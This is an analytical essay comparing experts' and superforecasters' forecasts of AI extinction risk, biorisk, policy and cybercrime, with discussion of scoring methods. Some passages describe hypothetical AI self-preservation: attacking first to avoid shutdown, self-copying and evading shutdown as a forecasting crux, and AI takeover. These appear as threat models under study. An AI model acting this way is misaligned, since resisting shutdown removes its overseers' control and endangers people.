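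Several participants blamed the format. In comments beneath the institute's posts, one said that only about a third of their group had joined the discussion. Another usually waited more than a week for feedback and by then had forgotten their own reasoning. Teammates were mostly anonymous and communicated in written comments, and one participant wanted to set up calls to discuss assumptions properly. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part, thought the discussion stopped being productive after a couple of weeks. He would have preferred to focus on a few central disagreements, such as when AGI would become dangerous, rather than 59 questions.

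These complaints are plausible, but few minds changed even among the most active participants. Low engagement therefore can't be the whole explanation.

The sides also relied on different comparisons. According to McCluskey, many superforecasters saw recent progress as more of the hype that had preceded earlier disappointments with AI. Others started from the difficulty of killing nearly everyone. One team noted that two million people live in the Sahara and about ten thousand in uncontacted tribes. Another argued that an AI would have no more reason to hunt down remote villagers than to exterminate the world's raccoons.

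People with higher forecasts replied that AI might kill people without targeting them. For example, it could remove oxygen from the atmosphere to stop metal corroding, or cool the planet to suit its computers. They said it might also attack first to stop people from shutting it down.

The argument about remote populations applies mainly to extinction and gives little reason to doubt that AI could kill 10% of humanity. Yet the groups' forecasts for that outcome differed almost as much as their forecasts for extinction. The more important disagreement must therefore have been over whether powerful AI would arrive, whether it would turn against people and whether people could stop it.

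### Who took part and how the organisers asked

Selection probably accounts for some of the gap, since the XPT's experts were far more likely than its superforecasters to have ties to effective altruism. One reader suggested that personality also mattered, though nobody tested this. Joining a months-long tournament is a stranger choice for an expert than for a superforecaster, so the experts who joined may have been unusually open to unconventional ideas.

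The AI Impacts surveys recruited more widely. In 2023, the median machine-learning researcher surveyed gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. Depending on the question's wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance. Worry about extinction therefore extends beyond the existential-risk community, although people who worry about AI may be more likely to answer such a survey.

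The survey's figures aren't directly comparable with the XPT's, because the survey's question also covered disempowerment, which people could survive. The median was higher, at 10%, when the wording specified that the cause would be people's inability to control AI, even though that is only one of the ways AI could lead to the same outcome and so should be no more likely. Different respondents answered each version, so individuals didn't necessarily contradict themselves.

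The XPT's background material may have influenced its participants too. For AI risk, it listed seven earlier estimates, four of which were 5%. A reader suggested that experts had stayed close to 5% while superforecasters were better at resisting it. A participant who gave a 22% chance of extinction suspected that forecasts had instead been pushed down, because people treated an earlier estimate of 10% as the extreme view and were reluctant to exceed it.

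Answer format can greatly change the general public's estimates. In a separate survey by the institute, the median estimate of extinction risk was 5% in one version and 1 in 15 million in another that asked for odds and gave different example probabilities. An employee of the institute expected a smaller effect on the XPT's participants, because most experts had already thought about the risk and superforecasters were used to working with probabilities. That is reasonable, but even a much smaller effect could change a median of 0.38% by a factor of several.

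Skilled generalists don't always give low estimates either. Metaculus users gave a 1.9% chance that an AI failure would kill more than 95% of humanity by 2100, five times the XPT superforecasters' figure for extinction. Samotsvety, the team of experienced forecasters, gave a 25% chance that AI with unintended goals would take over by 2100, unless another catastrophe came first. A takeover need not kill everyone, but that alone probably doesn't explain why Samotsvety's figure is so much higher than the other two.

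Another reader argued that forecasting extinction by AI is partly a geopolitical problem, because AI would probably have to win some kind of struggle with humanity, and AI specialists have no special knowledge of how governments and armies respond to threats. Superforecasters earned their reputation on geopolitical questions, so the reader thought their estimates deserve more weight. The reply was that geopolitical questions usually have useful base rates, whereas AI is technical and unfamiliar to most people, and has few precedents.

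The XPT partly tests the geopolitical argument. Nuclear specialists' median estimate of the risk of extinction by nuclear war was more than seven times as high as superforecasters'. The two should have been close if knowledge of conflict led people to lower estimates. This suggests that superforecasters' low estimates don't come mainly from knowing more about war, though the tournament had only 12 nuclear specialists, and some may have joined because they were worried.

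### A longer attempt to resolve the disagreement

In April and May 2023, the institute tried again with fewer people and a single subject, AI risk. It used an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to identify what divides them. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports that the project recruited 11 sceptics and 11 people who were concerned about AI. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The concerned participants were all domain experts, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism community.

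Participants forecast the chance that AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. The term meant either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or world output below $1 trillion a year. They spent eight weeks reading, writing forecasts and talking online and by video. The median sceptic worked for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31.

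The sceptics' median went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's from 25% to 20%. Debate explained little of this small convergence. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts said they did so because of the attention AI risk had started to get from policymakers and the public after GPT-4's release.

Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably didn't cause their disagreement. The project also had the video calls and narrower focus that XPT participants had wanted. The groups' continued disagreement is fairly strong evidence that a better format would not have produced agreement in the XPT. But the researchers chose participants who disagreed strongly, which made persuasion harder and means that the groups' estimates of 20% and 0.12% don't represent experts and superforecasters in general.

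### The search for questions that would change minds

The participants' main task was to find "cruxes", questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their forecasts for 2100. The answer to a good crux must be both uncertain and important. A question about an alarming event that nobody expects is a poor crux, because people will probably learn nothing from the answer.

Suppose a concerned forecaster gives a 25% chance of existential catastrophe and thinks some reassuring event has a 20% chance of happening by 2030. If it happens, the forecast falls to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, the forecast rises to 29.7%. The average of those two forecasts, weighted by how likely each outcome is, has to equal the original 25%, because someone who expected their forecast to fall on average should already have lowered it.

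Rosenberg and colleagues give this as an example of a fairly informative question. They compare each question with an imaginary oracle that would reveal whether AI will cause a catastrophe. For at least half the people in each group, at least one question was 5–10% or more as informative as the oracle's answer.

Finding a question that would bring the groups together was harder. The best one was whether METR or a similar organisation would find by 2030 that an AI model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics would become more worried if this happened, and the concerned group would become less worried if it didn't. The answer would be expected to narrow the gap between the median pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

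The Forecasting Research Institute suggests that no question did much better because two people who knew of a single question that would settle much of their disagreement would probably disagree less already. Several questions together might do more, but the project did not measure how their answers were related, so their combined effect can't be estimated from its data.

The groups also wanted different evidence. The concerned participants' best questions were mostly about alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend), while the sceptics' were mostly about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power. Both groups would also learn a lot from whether their own peers had changed their minds by 2030, probably because they would take such a change as a sign that important new evidence had emerged.

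Near-term economic effects and progress in many AI capabilities were not strong cruxes for either group. This helps explain how experts and superforecasters can give similar forecasts for benchmarks while disagreeing about extinction. Many of them don't think benchmark results would be much evidence about extinction.

*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) reached a similar result by interviewing people separately. It asked 21 experts and three superforecasters which events would change their forecasts of extinction by AI. The researchers turned the responses into 75 questions, and eight superforecasters estimated how much the answer to each would change their minds. The study then compared 13 of these questions with the ten most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites. Nine of the 13 were more informative than any of the popular ones. Among questions due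 by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones.

The most informative question was whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and governments would respond ineffectively. It was about 6% as informative as the oracle's answer, compared with only 0.14% for a popular question about when machines would match human intelligence. One trend-like question, about revenue from deep learning, ranked third at 1.7%. The ranking could easily change, because it comes from only eight raters, all relatively sceptical about AI risk.

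### What the two sides still disagreed about

| Median forecast in the adversarial collaboration | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% |
| More than 60% of humans die within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| Powerful AI by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| Severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

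The second row shows that the groups also disagreed widely about the deaths of 60% of humanity. This addresses the possible objection that the project's strict definition of catastrophe might have hidden some agreement, since some readers thought AI could take over without killing nearly everyone or shrinking the economy. However, the 60% question still left out a takeover in which most people survive.

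Both groups thought this century would very probably bring powerful AI, which the researchers defined as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant areas. But the concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, whereas the sceptics expected this about 400 years later. Some sceptics thought that AI would also need strong physical abilities to do severe damage, and that people would remain necessary for a long list of unusual tasks.

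The groups' forecasts of severe harm over a thousand years were much closer. These harms included extinction, a halving of the population, and average self-reported well-being below 4 out of 10. The sceptics spread the risk fairly evenly over the millennium, while the concerned group put most of it before 2100. The groups may agree less than their forecasts suggest, because they could have had different harms in mind. Participants in both groups also stressed that they had little confidence in forecasts so far ahead.

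These forecasts reflected more general differences in outlook. Sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, and distrusted arguments with several theoretical steps. Concerned participants gave such arguments more weight. They often started from the observation that humans drove many large mammals to extinction when they reached most continents, and expected a more intelligent AI to be similarly dangerous to people.

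Both outlooks are hard to test by 2030. The participants' short-range forecasts will be testable by then, but their accuracy may not show whose judgment to trust about 2100. The sceptics also took the risk seriously, and one wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

### AI and engineered epidemics

Forecasts of smaller disasters differ less. In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters how likely it was that an epidemic caused by people, deliberately or by accident, would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. They also asked how that chance would change if AI passed certain tests.

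The median expert put the risk of this deadly event at 0.3% for the year. The estimate rose to 1.5% if AI could match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers problems in complicated laboratory procedures. Skilled generalists gave similar estimates, both of the risk and of how much AI might increase it.

They made a similar mistake about AI, with most participants expecting that models would not reach that score until after 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, OpenAI's o3 had reached it by April 2025, within months of the survey. *AIs Are Expert-Level at Many Virology Skills* reports that o3 scored 43.8%, while virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities.

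Taken literally, the experts' conditional forecast means they should have raised their risk estimate fivefold once they learned of o3's result. But a test score doesn't show that an untrained person could do the laboratory work. The experts also thought that safeguards could remove most of the extra risk. They put the yearly risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza, but at 0.4% if developers also protected their models against misuse and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders.

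A later randomised trial by Active Site directly tested the laboratory skill of people with and without access to language models. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that superforecasters predicted the results more accurately than biosecurity or virology experts. After seeing the results, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the probability of a large outbreak in 2028.

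Their estimates also narrowed noticeably, unlike the XPT forecasts of AI extinction. The trial's results gave all respondents the same new evidence on a question that mattered to their forecasts, whereas XPT participants mostly had arguments to go on. Deference may also explain some of the narrowing, because respondents saw one another's forecasts along with the trial's results.

### LEAP's latest risk forecasts

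LEAP's ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, had questions on both a modest AI disaster and a global catastrophe. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) defines a modest disaster as an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does at least $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave a 62% chance of one by 2050, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%. Experts and superforecasters both thought that such a disaster, if it happens, has an even chance of happening by 2035.

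Superforecasters were therefore slightly more pessimistic than experts on this question about an event. This may be because accidents of that size already happen without AI. Unlike with extinction, forecasters can start from the record of infrastructure failures, cyberattacks and transport accidents, then estimate how often AI will be responsible.

The institute asked for forecasts of a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, with separate forecasts for slow and rapid AI progress up to 2030. The table shows the experts' median forecasts.

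| AI-caused catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Without a specified scenario, LEAP's experts gave 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). The XPT's AI experts gave 0.35% and 5% in 2022. The LEAP estimate for 2050 is less than half the XPT estimate, despite four years of rapid progress in between. The most likely reason is that LEAP recruited a broader group, which supports the idea that selection raised the XPT experts' estimates.

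The median expert attributed about 67% of the total catastrophic risk this century to AI if progress is rapid, but only about 30% if it is slow. People who gave high shares argued that AI is becoming involved in every route to disaster, so a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. Others considered nuclear war and natural pandemics substantial dangers even without AI. Two forecasters could therefore expect the same pandemic or war but disagree about whether AI caused it.

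The institute's summary of the wave gives catastrophe medians for experts but not for superforecasters. The two groups agree closely on smaller disasters, but this doesn't show whether they have also moved closer on catastrophe, because in the XPT the ratio between their forecasts was largest for the outcomes they considered least likely.

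## Laws, company decisions and security incidents

Karger named regulation and risk as subjects on which experts and superforecasters really disagree. Policy forecasts should be easier to check than extinction forecasts, because many questions about laws and export controls are settled within a year or two. But most policy forecasts come from mixed crowds, so known outcomes are easier to find than comparisons between the two groups.

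### Policy questions that both groups answered

In LEAP's ninth wave, panelists forecast when the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance of this by 2030. The median expert gave a 25% chance by 2028 and a 75% chance by 2034.

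Identical medians are weak evidence against a split, since people also tend to answer 50% when they have little idea. Panelists who expected an early restriction cited Anthropic's decision to hold back its Mythos model, which they took as a sign that models had become dangerous. They also cited enforcement powers under the EU's AI Act that were due to take effect in August 2026. Others thought that voluntary restraint by companies would replace government action, and that governments usually regulate how people use a product rather than whether a company can release it.

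The two groups also agreed about how many of the world's ten largest economies would be authoritarian in 2040. The Economist Intelligence Unit's index currently classes two of them, China and Russia, as authoritarian. Both groups' median forecast was also about two, and a forecast of no change is easy to agree on. The median expert gave a 25% chance that the number would reach at least four if AI progress is rapid.

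*The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* reports a larger difference, from a three-hour workshop with six professional forecasters and five specialists in US AI policy. They estimated the chance that a project led by the US government would build the first AI system able to speed up AI research tenfold, assuming that someone in the US develops such a system by 2035. A project counted only if the government controlled when training started and stopped, and received the finished model. The forecasters' average estimate was 28%, and the specialists' was 40%.

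The specialists' figure is only 1.4 times the forecasters', a far smaller ratio than in the XPT's extinction forecasts. The difference between the two groups could be due to chance, since there were only eleven participants and their 90% ranges ran from 11% to 61% on average.

The organisers gave everyone the same data on 35 past American innovations. The government had led 78% of the megaprojects but only 23% of the earlier AI developments, so an estimate could depend heavily on which precedents a forecaster thought were closest. As in the XPT, discussion changed the estimates little.

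In 2023 Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, brought together about 20 professional forecasters and specialists to assess AI policies. Participants thought meaningful US action before 2027 was unlikely and were pessimistic about an international treaty. The published results don't show whether the two groups agreed, because the organisers gave only one median for each question, usually based on five or six people drawn from both groups.

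Whether experts and superforecasters disagree about AI policy is therefore largely untested. LEAP's results are evidence that they don't, while the workshop on government projects offers slight evidence that they do. None of these forecasts has a known outcome yet.

Policy experts' accuracy is hard to measure partly because they seldom give numbers. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who co-led the Good Judgment Project, argues in Harvard Kennedy School's *How should policymakers use forecasting?* that prominent experts have little to gain from numerical forecasts and can lose status if they are wrong. They prefer phrases such as "a distinct possibility", which can mean anything from 20% to 80%. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026), for example, describes the perceived likelihood of comprehensive federal measures against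 catastrophic AI risk in the next five to ten years as low, which is too vague to be given a Brier score.

### Export controls and laws with known outcomes

The RAND Forecasting Initiative has more policy questions with known outcomes. This public forecasting site, now closed, succeeded INFER, a University of Maryland programme. It combined forecasts from analysts, specialists and members of the public, and its archive has 298 scored questions on many subjects. The site's selected professionals were more accurate than its wider crowd in 2024, according to *RAND’s 2024 Forecasting Impact Overview*. That result covers every topic and doesn't compare the professionals with specialists in AI policy.

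In RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the United States implement new or expanded export controls* (2025), the site's crowd forecast whether broad new US export controls on AI chips, cloud computing or model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) would take effect between May and December 2025. The crowd's probability was about 55% on 9 May (RAND Forecasting Initiative, *Forecasted Questions*, 2025) and about 56% on 31 July. It had fallen to 10% by early December, and the final forecast was 5%. No qualifying controls took effect.

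The final forecast has an excellent Brier score of 0.0025, but the July forecast scores 0.31, worse than always answering 50%. By December, most of the period had passed without new controls, so the crowd's late accuracy is little evidence that it could predict policy in advance.

The earlier forecasts were still reasonable. In January 2025 the Biden administration had issued an export-control rule that largely exempted 18 close allies, set quotas for most other countries and created a presumption against licences for China or Russia. The Trump administration abandoned this rule in May, just before it was due to take full effect, and promised a replacement, according to RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the United States government implement new or expanded export controls* (2025). Many forecasters were probably expecting that replacement. In December Trump instead loosened controls by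 announcing that the government would license sales of Nvidia's H200 chip, according to Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen*.

A few people made these decisions, and forecasters had no long series of similar decisions to extrapolate from. A new president who dislikes an export rule can cancel it, but one person's change of plan usually makes little difference to a benchmark trend, because thousands of researchers and companies contribute to it.

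The same RAND Forecasting Initiative crowd was much more confident that Congress would not regulate AI. On 1 May 2025 it gave about a 4% chance of a substantive federal AI law before 2026. Its final forecast in *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation that substantively regulates* was 1%, and no such law passed. Even the early forecast scores 0.0016, but anyone who assumed Congress would do nothing would have scored about as well.

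That assumption will occasionally fail badly. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Will there be major AI legislation before 2025?* argues that Congress can act very suddenly when its leaders want to. The first US law concerning AI was part of a defence bill that became law on 1 January 2021, after the pandemic had disrupted the legislative calendar. Expectations are also more likely to affect legislation than to affect benchmark scores because, as the essay points out, legislators who think a bill is hopeless may not work on it.

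Laws are easier to predict once they are near the end of a formal process. After EU negotiators reached a political agreement in December 2023 on the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, mostly procedural steps remained. Schoenegger (2021), in *When will the EU pass the AI Act?*, had asked Metaculus users for the date. The final median of 55 forecasters was 30 May 2024, and the Act passed on 21 May. Beck, Aldred and Morrison (2023), in *Will the EU AI Act implement regulations on foundation models?*, asked whether the Act would cover the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. The final forecast was a 99% chance that it would, and it did.

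### How wording decides the answer

A forecast about a law may need to account for the delay between passage and publication. Good Judgment Open's *Will the adopted EU Artificial Intelligence (AI) Act be published* (2023) was about whether the Act would appear in the EU's official journal before 25 May 2024. The crowd's final forecast was 16%, and the answer was no, even though the Act had passed four days before the deadline. Someone who correctly predicted when the Act would pass but overlooked the delay before publication would have scored badly.

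LEAP's question about restricted releases had a similar problem within days of the survey closing. On 12 June 2026, the US government suspended all foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. The Forecasting Research Institute decided that this didn't count, because Anthropic had already released the models. A panelist who expected the government to intervene against a leading model almost immediately therefore gets no credit yet, even though the government did intervene.

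In November 2025, the RAND Forecasting Initiative opened a question about export controls on frontier AI by the end of July 2026. It would be hard to decide whether the same directive counts. Controls had to apply broadly, not just to a single country or entity, and the directive applied to people from every foreign country but only to one company's models.

Forecasters on such questions are partly predicting how someone else will interpret the criteria, and question writers can't entirely avoid this. More precise criteria leave less to the judge but exclude events that most people would consider relevant. For the federal law question, the RAND Forecasting Initiative listed the kinds of binding requirement that would count, then let its staff decide unclear cases according to the "spirit" of the criteria. It also had to explain why the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which bans the publication of intimate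 AI-generated images without consent, did not regulate AI systems.

### OpenAI's published risk levels

Company decisions raise the same difficulties. AI Digest's survey at the end of 2024 included four questions about OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a 2023 policy under which the company rated its models' dangers as low, medium, high or critical. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports that respondents estimated the chance that OpenAI would report a higher rating by the end of 2025. The ratings described models before the company added safeguards.

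The table gives the results from Epoch AI. The last column scores each median as if it were one person's forecast.

| Risk area | Increase | Median forecast | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low to medium | 60% | Yes | 0.16 |
| Model autonomy | Low to medium | 65% | Yes | 0.12 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Medium to high | 30% | Yes | 0.49 |
| Persuasion | Medium to high | 40% | Void | – |

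OpenAI's Deep Research, a system for writing research reports, reached the medium risk level for cybersecurity, and its o3-mini model reached that level for autonomy. Epoch AI finds the two correct forecasts unsurprising because both risks depend heavily on coding and computer use, which respondents already expected to improve quickly.

Respondents did worse on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk. Many argued that models would struggle to invent truly new threats, and Epoch AI thinks they were right. But a model could also reach the high level by giving someone with basic training enough help to create a threat, and GPT-5.2 seems to have done so. Biosecurity experts had similarly underestimated models' skill in virology.

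Some respondents may also have thought that OpenAI would avoid reporting a high risk. This probably explains only a small part of the error, since the company would have had the same motive in the other areas.

In April 2025 OpenAI replaced the framework. The new version tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself. It has no category for persuasion, which OpenAI said it would address in other ways, such as by restricting political campaigning with its products and investigating misuse. The persuasion question therefore has no answer, so even a forecaster who knew exactly how persuasive the next models would be could not have answered it correctly.

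The change also nearly voided the question on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk. In May 2025 Binksmith and colleagues expected to mark it as ambiguous because the new framework measured that risk differently, but the final results count it as a yes. The median forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.14 without this question and 0.26 with it, which is slightly worse than always answering 50%. Three questions are too few to measure skill, and even this result depends on whether the revised category is close enough to the original.

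The terms of questions about trends can also change, since organisations revise benchmarks and stop updating tables, but researchers can often run a new model on the old test. Only OpenAI can issue an OpenAI risk rating, so once the company drops a category, no other measurement can settle the question as written.

### Cybercrime and security incidents

Some security questions are closer to trends than to events. The FBI reported $10.3 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2022 and nearly $21 billion in 2025. In LEAP's ninth wave, experts forecast future losses under slow and rapid AI progress, and the Forecasting Research Institute reports the medians.

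| AI progress up to 2030 | Losses in 2026 | Losses in 2028 | Losses in 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | $25 billion | $35 billion | $46 billion |
| Rapid | $31 billion | $50 billion | $70 billion |

Losses grew by about 27% a year from 2022 to 2025. The median forecast for 2031 implies growth of only 14% a year if AI progress is slow and 22% if it is rapid. Extending the recent trend would give about $87 billion in 2031, well above both medians. But experts gave a one-in-four chance that losses would reach at least $93 billion if progress is rapid.

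Many panelists expected deepfakes, automated targeting and personalised messages to increase fraud, and those with high forecasts thought AI would help attackers more than defenders. Yet even in the rapid scenario, the panel expected losses to grow more slowly than before, which is odd. Perhaps panelists expected defences to improve eventually, or doubted that such fast growth could last, as the XPT's participants had doubted that spending on AI could keep growing so fast.

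Single incidents are harder to forecast than yearly losses. On LEAP's question about a modest AI disaster, panelists most often expected the cause to be a cyberattack or an AI error in critical infrastructure, followed by military systems. Both experts and superforecasters gave a 25% chance that such an event will happen by 2031 if it happens by 2050. Combined with their forecasts for 2050, that is roughly a 16% chance by 2031 for experts and 18% for superforecasters. Whether an attack counts may depend on how much of the work AI did, which investigators may struggle to establish when people and AI tools carry it out together.

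## Numeric and yes-or-no questions on Metaculus

Metaculus users forecast AI trends, thresholds and events on the same site, so their record could help show which kind people forecast best. However, the main published analysis of that record compares numeric questions with yes-or-no questions, and that division doesn't match the one between trends and events.

### The 2023 track record

In *Exploring Metaculus's AI Track Record*, Metaculus (2023) scored forecasts on all of its AI questions with known outcomes. About 2,000 people had made 10,497 forecasts on 64 yes-or-no questions, and about 1,100 had made 13,683 forecasts on 88 numeric ones. Lower scores are better in the table.

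| Forecast | Yes-or-no questions (Brier score) | Numeric questions (CRPS) |
|---|---|---|
| Community Prediction | 0.207 | 0.096 |
| Metaculus Prediction | 0.182 | 0.103 |
| Uninformed forecast | 0.25 | 0.172 |

The uninformed forecast is 50% on every yes-or-no question and probability spread evenly over the range on every numeric one. Metaculus averaged each score over the time a question was open, so a forecast that stood for two months counted twice as much as one that stood for a month.

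The Community Prediction's score was 17% lower than the uninformed forecast's on yes-or-no questions and 44% lower on numeric ones. The Metaculus Prediction was clearly better than the Community Prediction on yes-or-no questions but slightly worse on numeric ones. One of the analysts explained in the comments that the crowd had been overconfident on its worst numeric questions. The Metaculus Prediction makes forecasts more extreme, which adds to the error when they are already overconfident.

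### Was 0.207 "near chance"?

Earlier in 2023, a critic pointed out that Metaculus's track-record page showed a Brier score of 0.237 for the community's AI forecasts, and called the forecasts close to random. Metaculus replied that the score covered only a small subset of its AI questions, and that even a very good forecaster can score close to 0.25 if the questions are uncertain enough.

A forecaster who knows and reports an event's true probability, p, gets a Brier score of (1 − p)² if the event happens and p² if it doesn't, so the expected score is p(1 − p). That is 0.25 when p is 50% and 0.21 when p is 30% or 70%. Lower scores are better, so when p is between about 29% and 71%, this forecaster would do worse on average than the Metaculus crowd, which scored 0.207.

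Metaculus also simulated how a perfectly calibrated crowd would score on the 64 questions. It treated the crowd's average probability on each question as the true one, then repeatedly drew random outcomes and scored the crowd against them. Nearly a quarter of the simulated scores were worse than the real score of 0.207. Metaculus concluded that the real score is compatible with good calibration, but acknowledged that this isn't proof.

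A crowd can have a Brier score in line with good calibration and still overestimate how many AI developments will happen. In *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions*, Dillon (2021) looked at 41 yes-or-no questions about whether some AI development would happen by a given date, using the community's forecast a quarter of the way through each question's life. The Brier score was 0.2027, almost exactly the 0.2032 expected if the forecasts were perfectly calibrated. But the forecasts implied that about 17 of the developments would happen, and only 11 did. If the probabilities had been right and the outcomes independent, there would have been a 2.5% chance of 11 or fewer happening. The true chance is probably higher, because one advance in AI can settle several questions, so the outcomes probably weren't independent.

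The 50% baseline is also easy for the crowd to beat. Metaculus' *FutureEval spring results* notes that about 70% of questions on the site's main feed resolve "no". Someone who knew only this could answer 30% every time and would score 0.21 on a set where 70% of questions resolved "no", about the same as the crowd's 0.207. The same rule would do worse on a set with more "yes" resolutions, scoring 0.25 if 40% resolved "yes". On Dillon's 41 questions, it would have scored 0.197, slightly better than the community.

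Metaculus was therefore right that a score of 0.207 doesn't mean its users were guessing. The critic still had a point, because the community's yes-or-no forecasts may have added little beyond knowing that most things people ask about don't happen on time. The Metaculus Prediction's score of 0.182 and the numeric record are better evidence of skill. Metaculus resampled its numeric questions and found a less than 0.1% chance that the forecasts would do as badly as an even spread.

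### Why the better numeric score doesn't show that trends are easier

The scores 0.096 and 0.207 can't be compared directly because their baselines differ. Measuring each score against its own baseline, as in the 44% and 17% above, only partly solves this problem.

The rest comes from the range of possible answers. The writer of a numeric question chooses its lowest and highest values, and Metaculus rescales that range to run from 0 to 1 before scoring. Suppose a forecaster expects a training run to cost between $40 million and $60 million, with every value equally likely, and it ends up costing $60 million. The next table shows this forecast's score on two versions of the question.

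| Range of the question | CRPS of the forecast | CRPS of an even spread | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 to $100 million | 0.067 | 0.093 | 29% |
| $0 to $1 billion | 0.007 | 0.277 | 98% |

The forecast and the outcome are the same in both rows. The second version looks far better because the forecaster gets credit for ruling out values that nobody thought likely, which span hundreds of millions of dollars in the wide range. Ranges this lopsided were probably not typical of Metaculus's AI questions. If outcomes had been scattered evenly across the ranges, an even spread would have averaged 0.167, close to the 0.172 it actually averaged. But less extreme choices of range still affect the score.

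Metaculus has since adopted a "Baseline score", which removes the numeric advantage by design. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* describes a scale on which an uninformed forecast scores 0 and a perfect yes-or-no forecast scores 100. Numeric forecasts have no natural equivalent of 100, because a forecaster can always concentrate more probability on the exact answer. Metaculus therefore chose the numeric scale to give the two formats roughly the same average, so comparing the averages can't show whether one format is easier. By November 2023, both averaged 13 across the whole site.

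Metaculus sorted its AI questions only by format, so even a fair comparison of the formats would not compare trends with events. Some of the numeric questions were about thresholds, such as the date of the first general AI system, and a yes-or-no question can be about a trend, such as whether the best score on a benchmark will pass 80% by December. The site's AI questions also cover laws, export bans, company strategy and the popularity of research fields.

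Forecasts on date questions are also hard to assess because the questions with early answers resolve first. In Dillon's study, seven of 41 date questions had resolved, six of them earlier than the crowd expected. This is weak evidence that AI was moving faster than forecast, because developments that were running late had not yet been counted. Dillon therefore checked the unresolved questions as well. Of five developments that the crowd had thought at least 75% likely to have happened by then, only two had.

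Dillon's results for other numeric questions suggest the opposite of Metaculus's. For each of 16 questions, the crowd gave a range that it thought had a 50% chance of containing the answer. If the crowd had been well calibrated, about eight of the ranges would have contained the answer, but only two did. If the questions were independent, a well-calibrated crowd would have about a 1 in 480 chance of doing that badly. Dillon suggested that numeric questions were harder than yes-or-no questions.

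Both successful ranges were for the number of papers researchers would publish on a topic in a given year, which Dillon thought people could predict mostly by extending the trend. Another question was about how many machines would pass a certain speed on Graph500, a test for supercomputers. Forecasters had to guess whether people would keep submitting results to it. This is slight evidence, based on only two successes, that numeric questions were easier when forecasters could mostly extend a trend.

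### A tournament of trend questions

The closest thing to a test of trend-like questions alone is a tournament that Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, commissioned from Metaculus in 2019. It offered prize money and had 111 questions, due between six months and more than six years later. In an analysis for Open Philanthropy (2023), Javier Prieto scored the 69 questions that had clear answers by June 2023, using the Metaculus Prediction at the time each question closed.

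Prieto first checked whether forecasters had expected too much or too little progress by recording the percentile of the forecast at which each outcome fell. An outcome was at the 90th percentile, for example, if the forecast gave a 90% chance to lower values. A well-calibrated forecaster's outcomes are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and a statistical test over all 69 questions showed no clear departure from that. The results looked different when Prieto separated them by subject.

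| Subject | Examples | Forecasts were |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | Best scores on image and text tests | Too low |
| Computing power | Chip performance per dollar, total power of the top 500 supercomputers | Too high |
| Publications | New preprints in one area of machine learning | Too high |
| Economic indicators | Market value of technology companies | Slightly too high, possibly by chance |

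Errors in opposite directions can cancel completely in a test like this. Suppose the benchmark results are spread evenly between the 50th and 100th percentiles of the forecasts, and an equal number of computing results are spread evenly between 0 and the 50th. The combined percentiles would be spread evenly from 0 to 100, as if the forecaster were well calibrated, even though every benchmark forecast was too low and every computing forecast too high. A reader who trusted a new benchmark forecast because of the combined record would probably underestimate progress.

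The forecasts may also have been overconfident in a way the combined result doesn't show. Prieto found that when a forecast was too optimistic, the outcome was more likely to fall below the 10th percentile than between the 10th and the 50th. If about half the forecasts were too optimistic, more than a quarter of all outcomes fell below the 10th percentile, compared with the tenth expected from calibrated forecasts. With only 69 questions, the test could easily miss a difference of that size.

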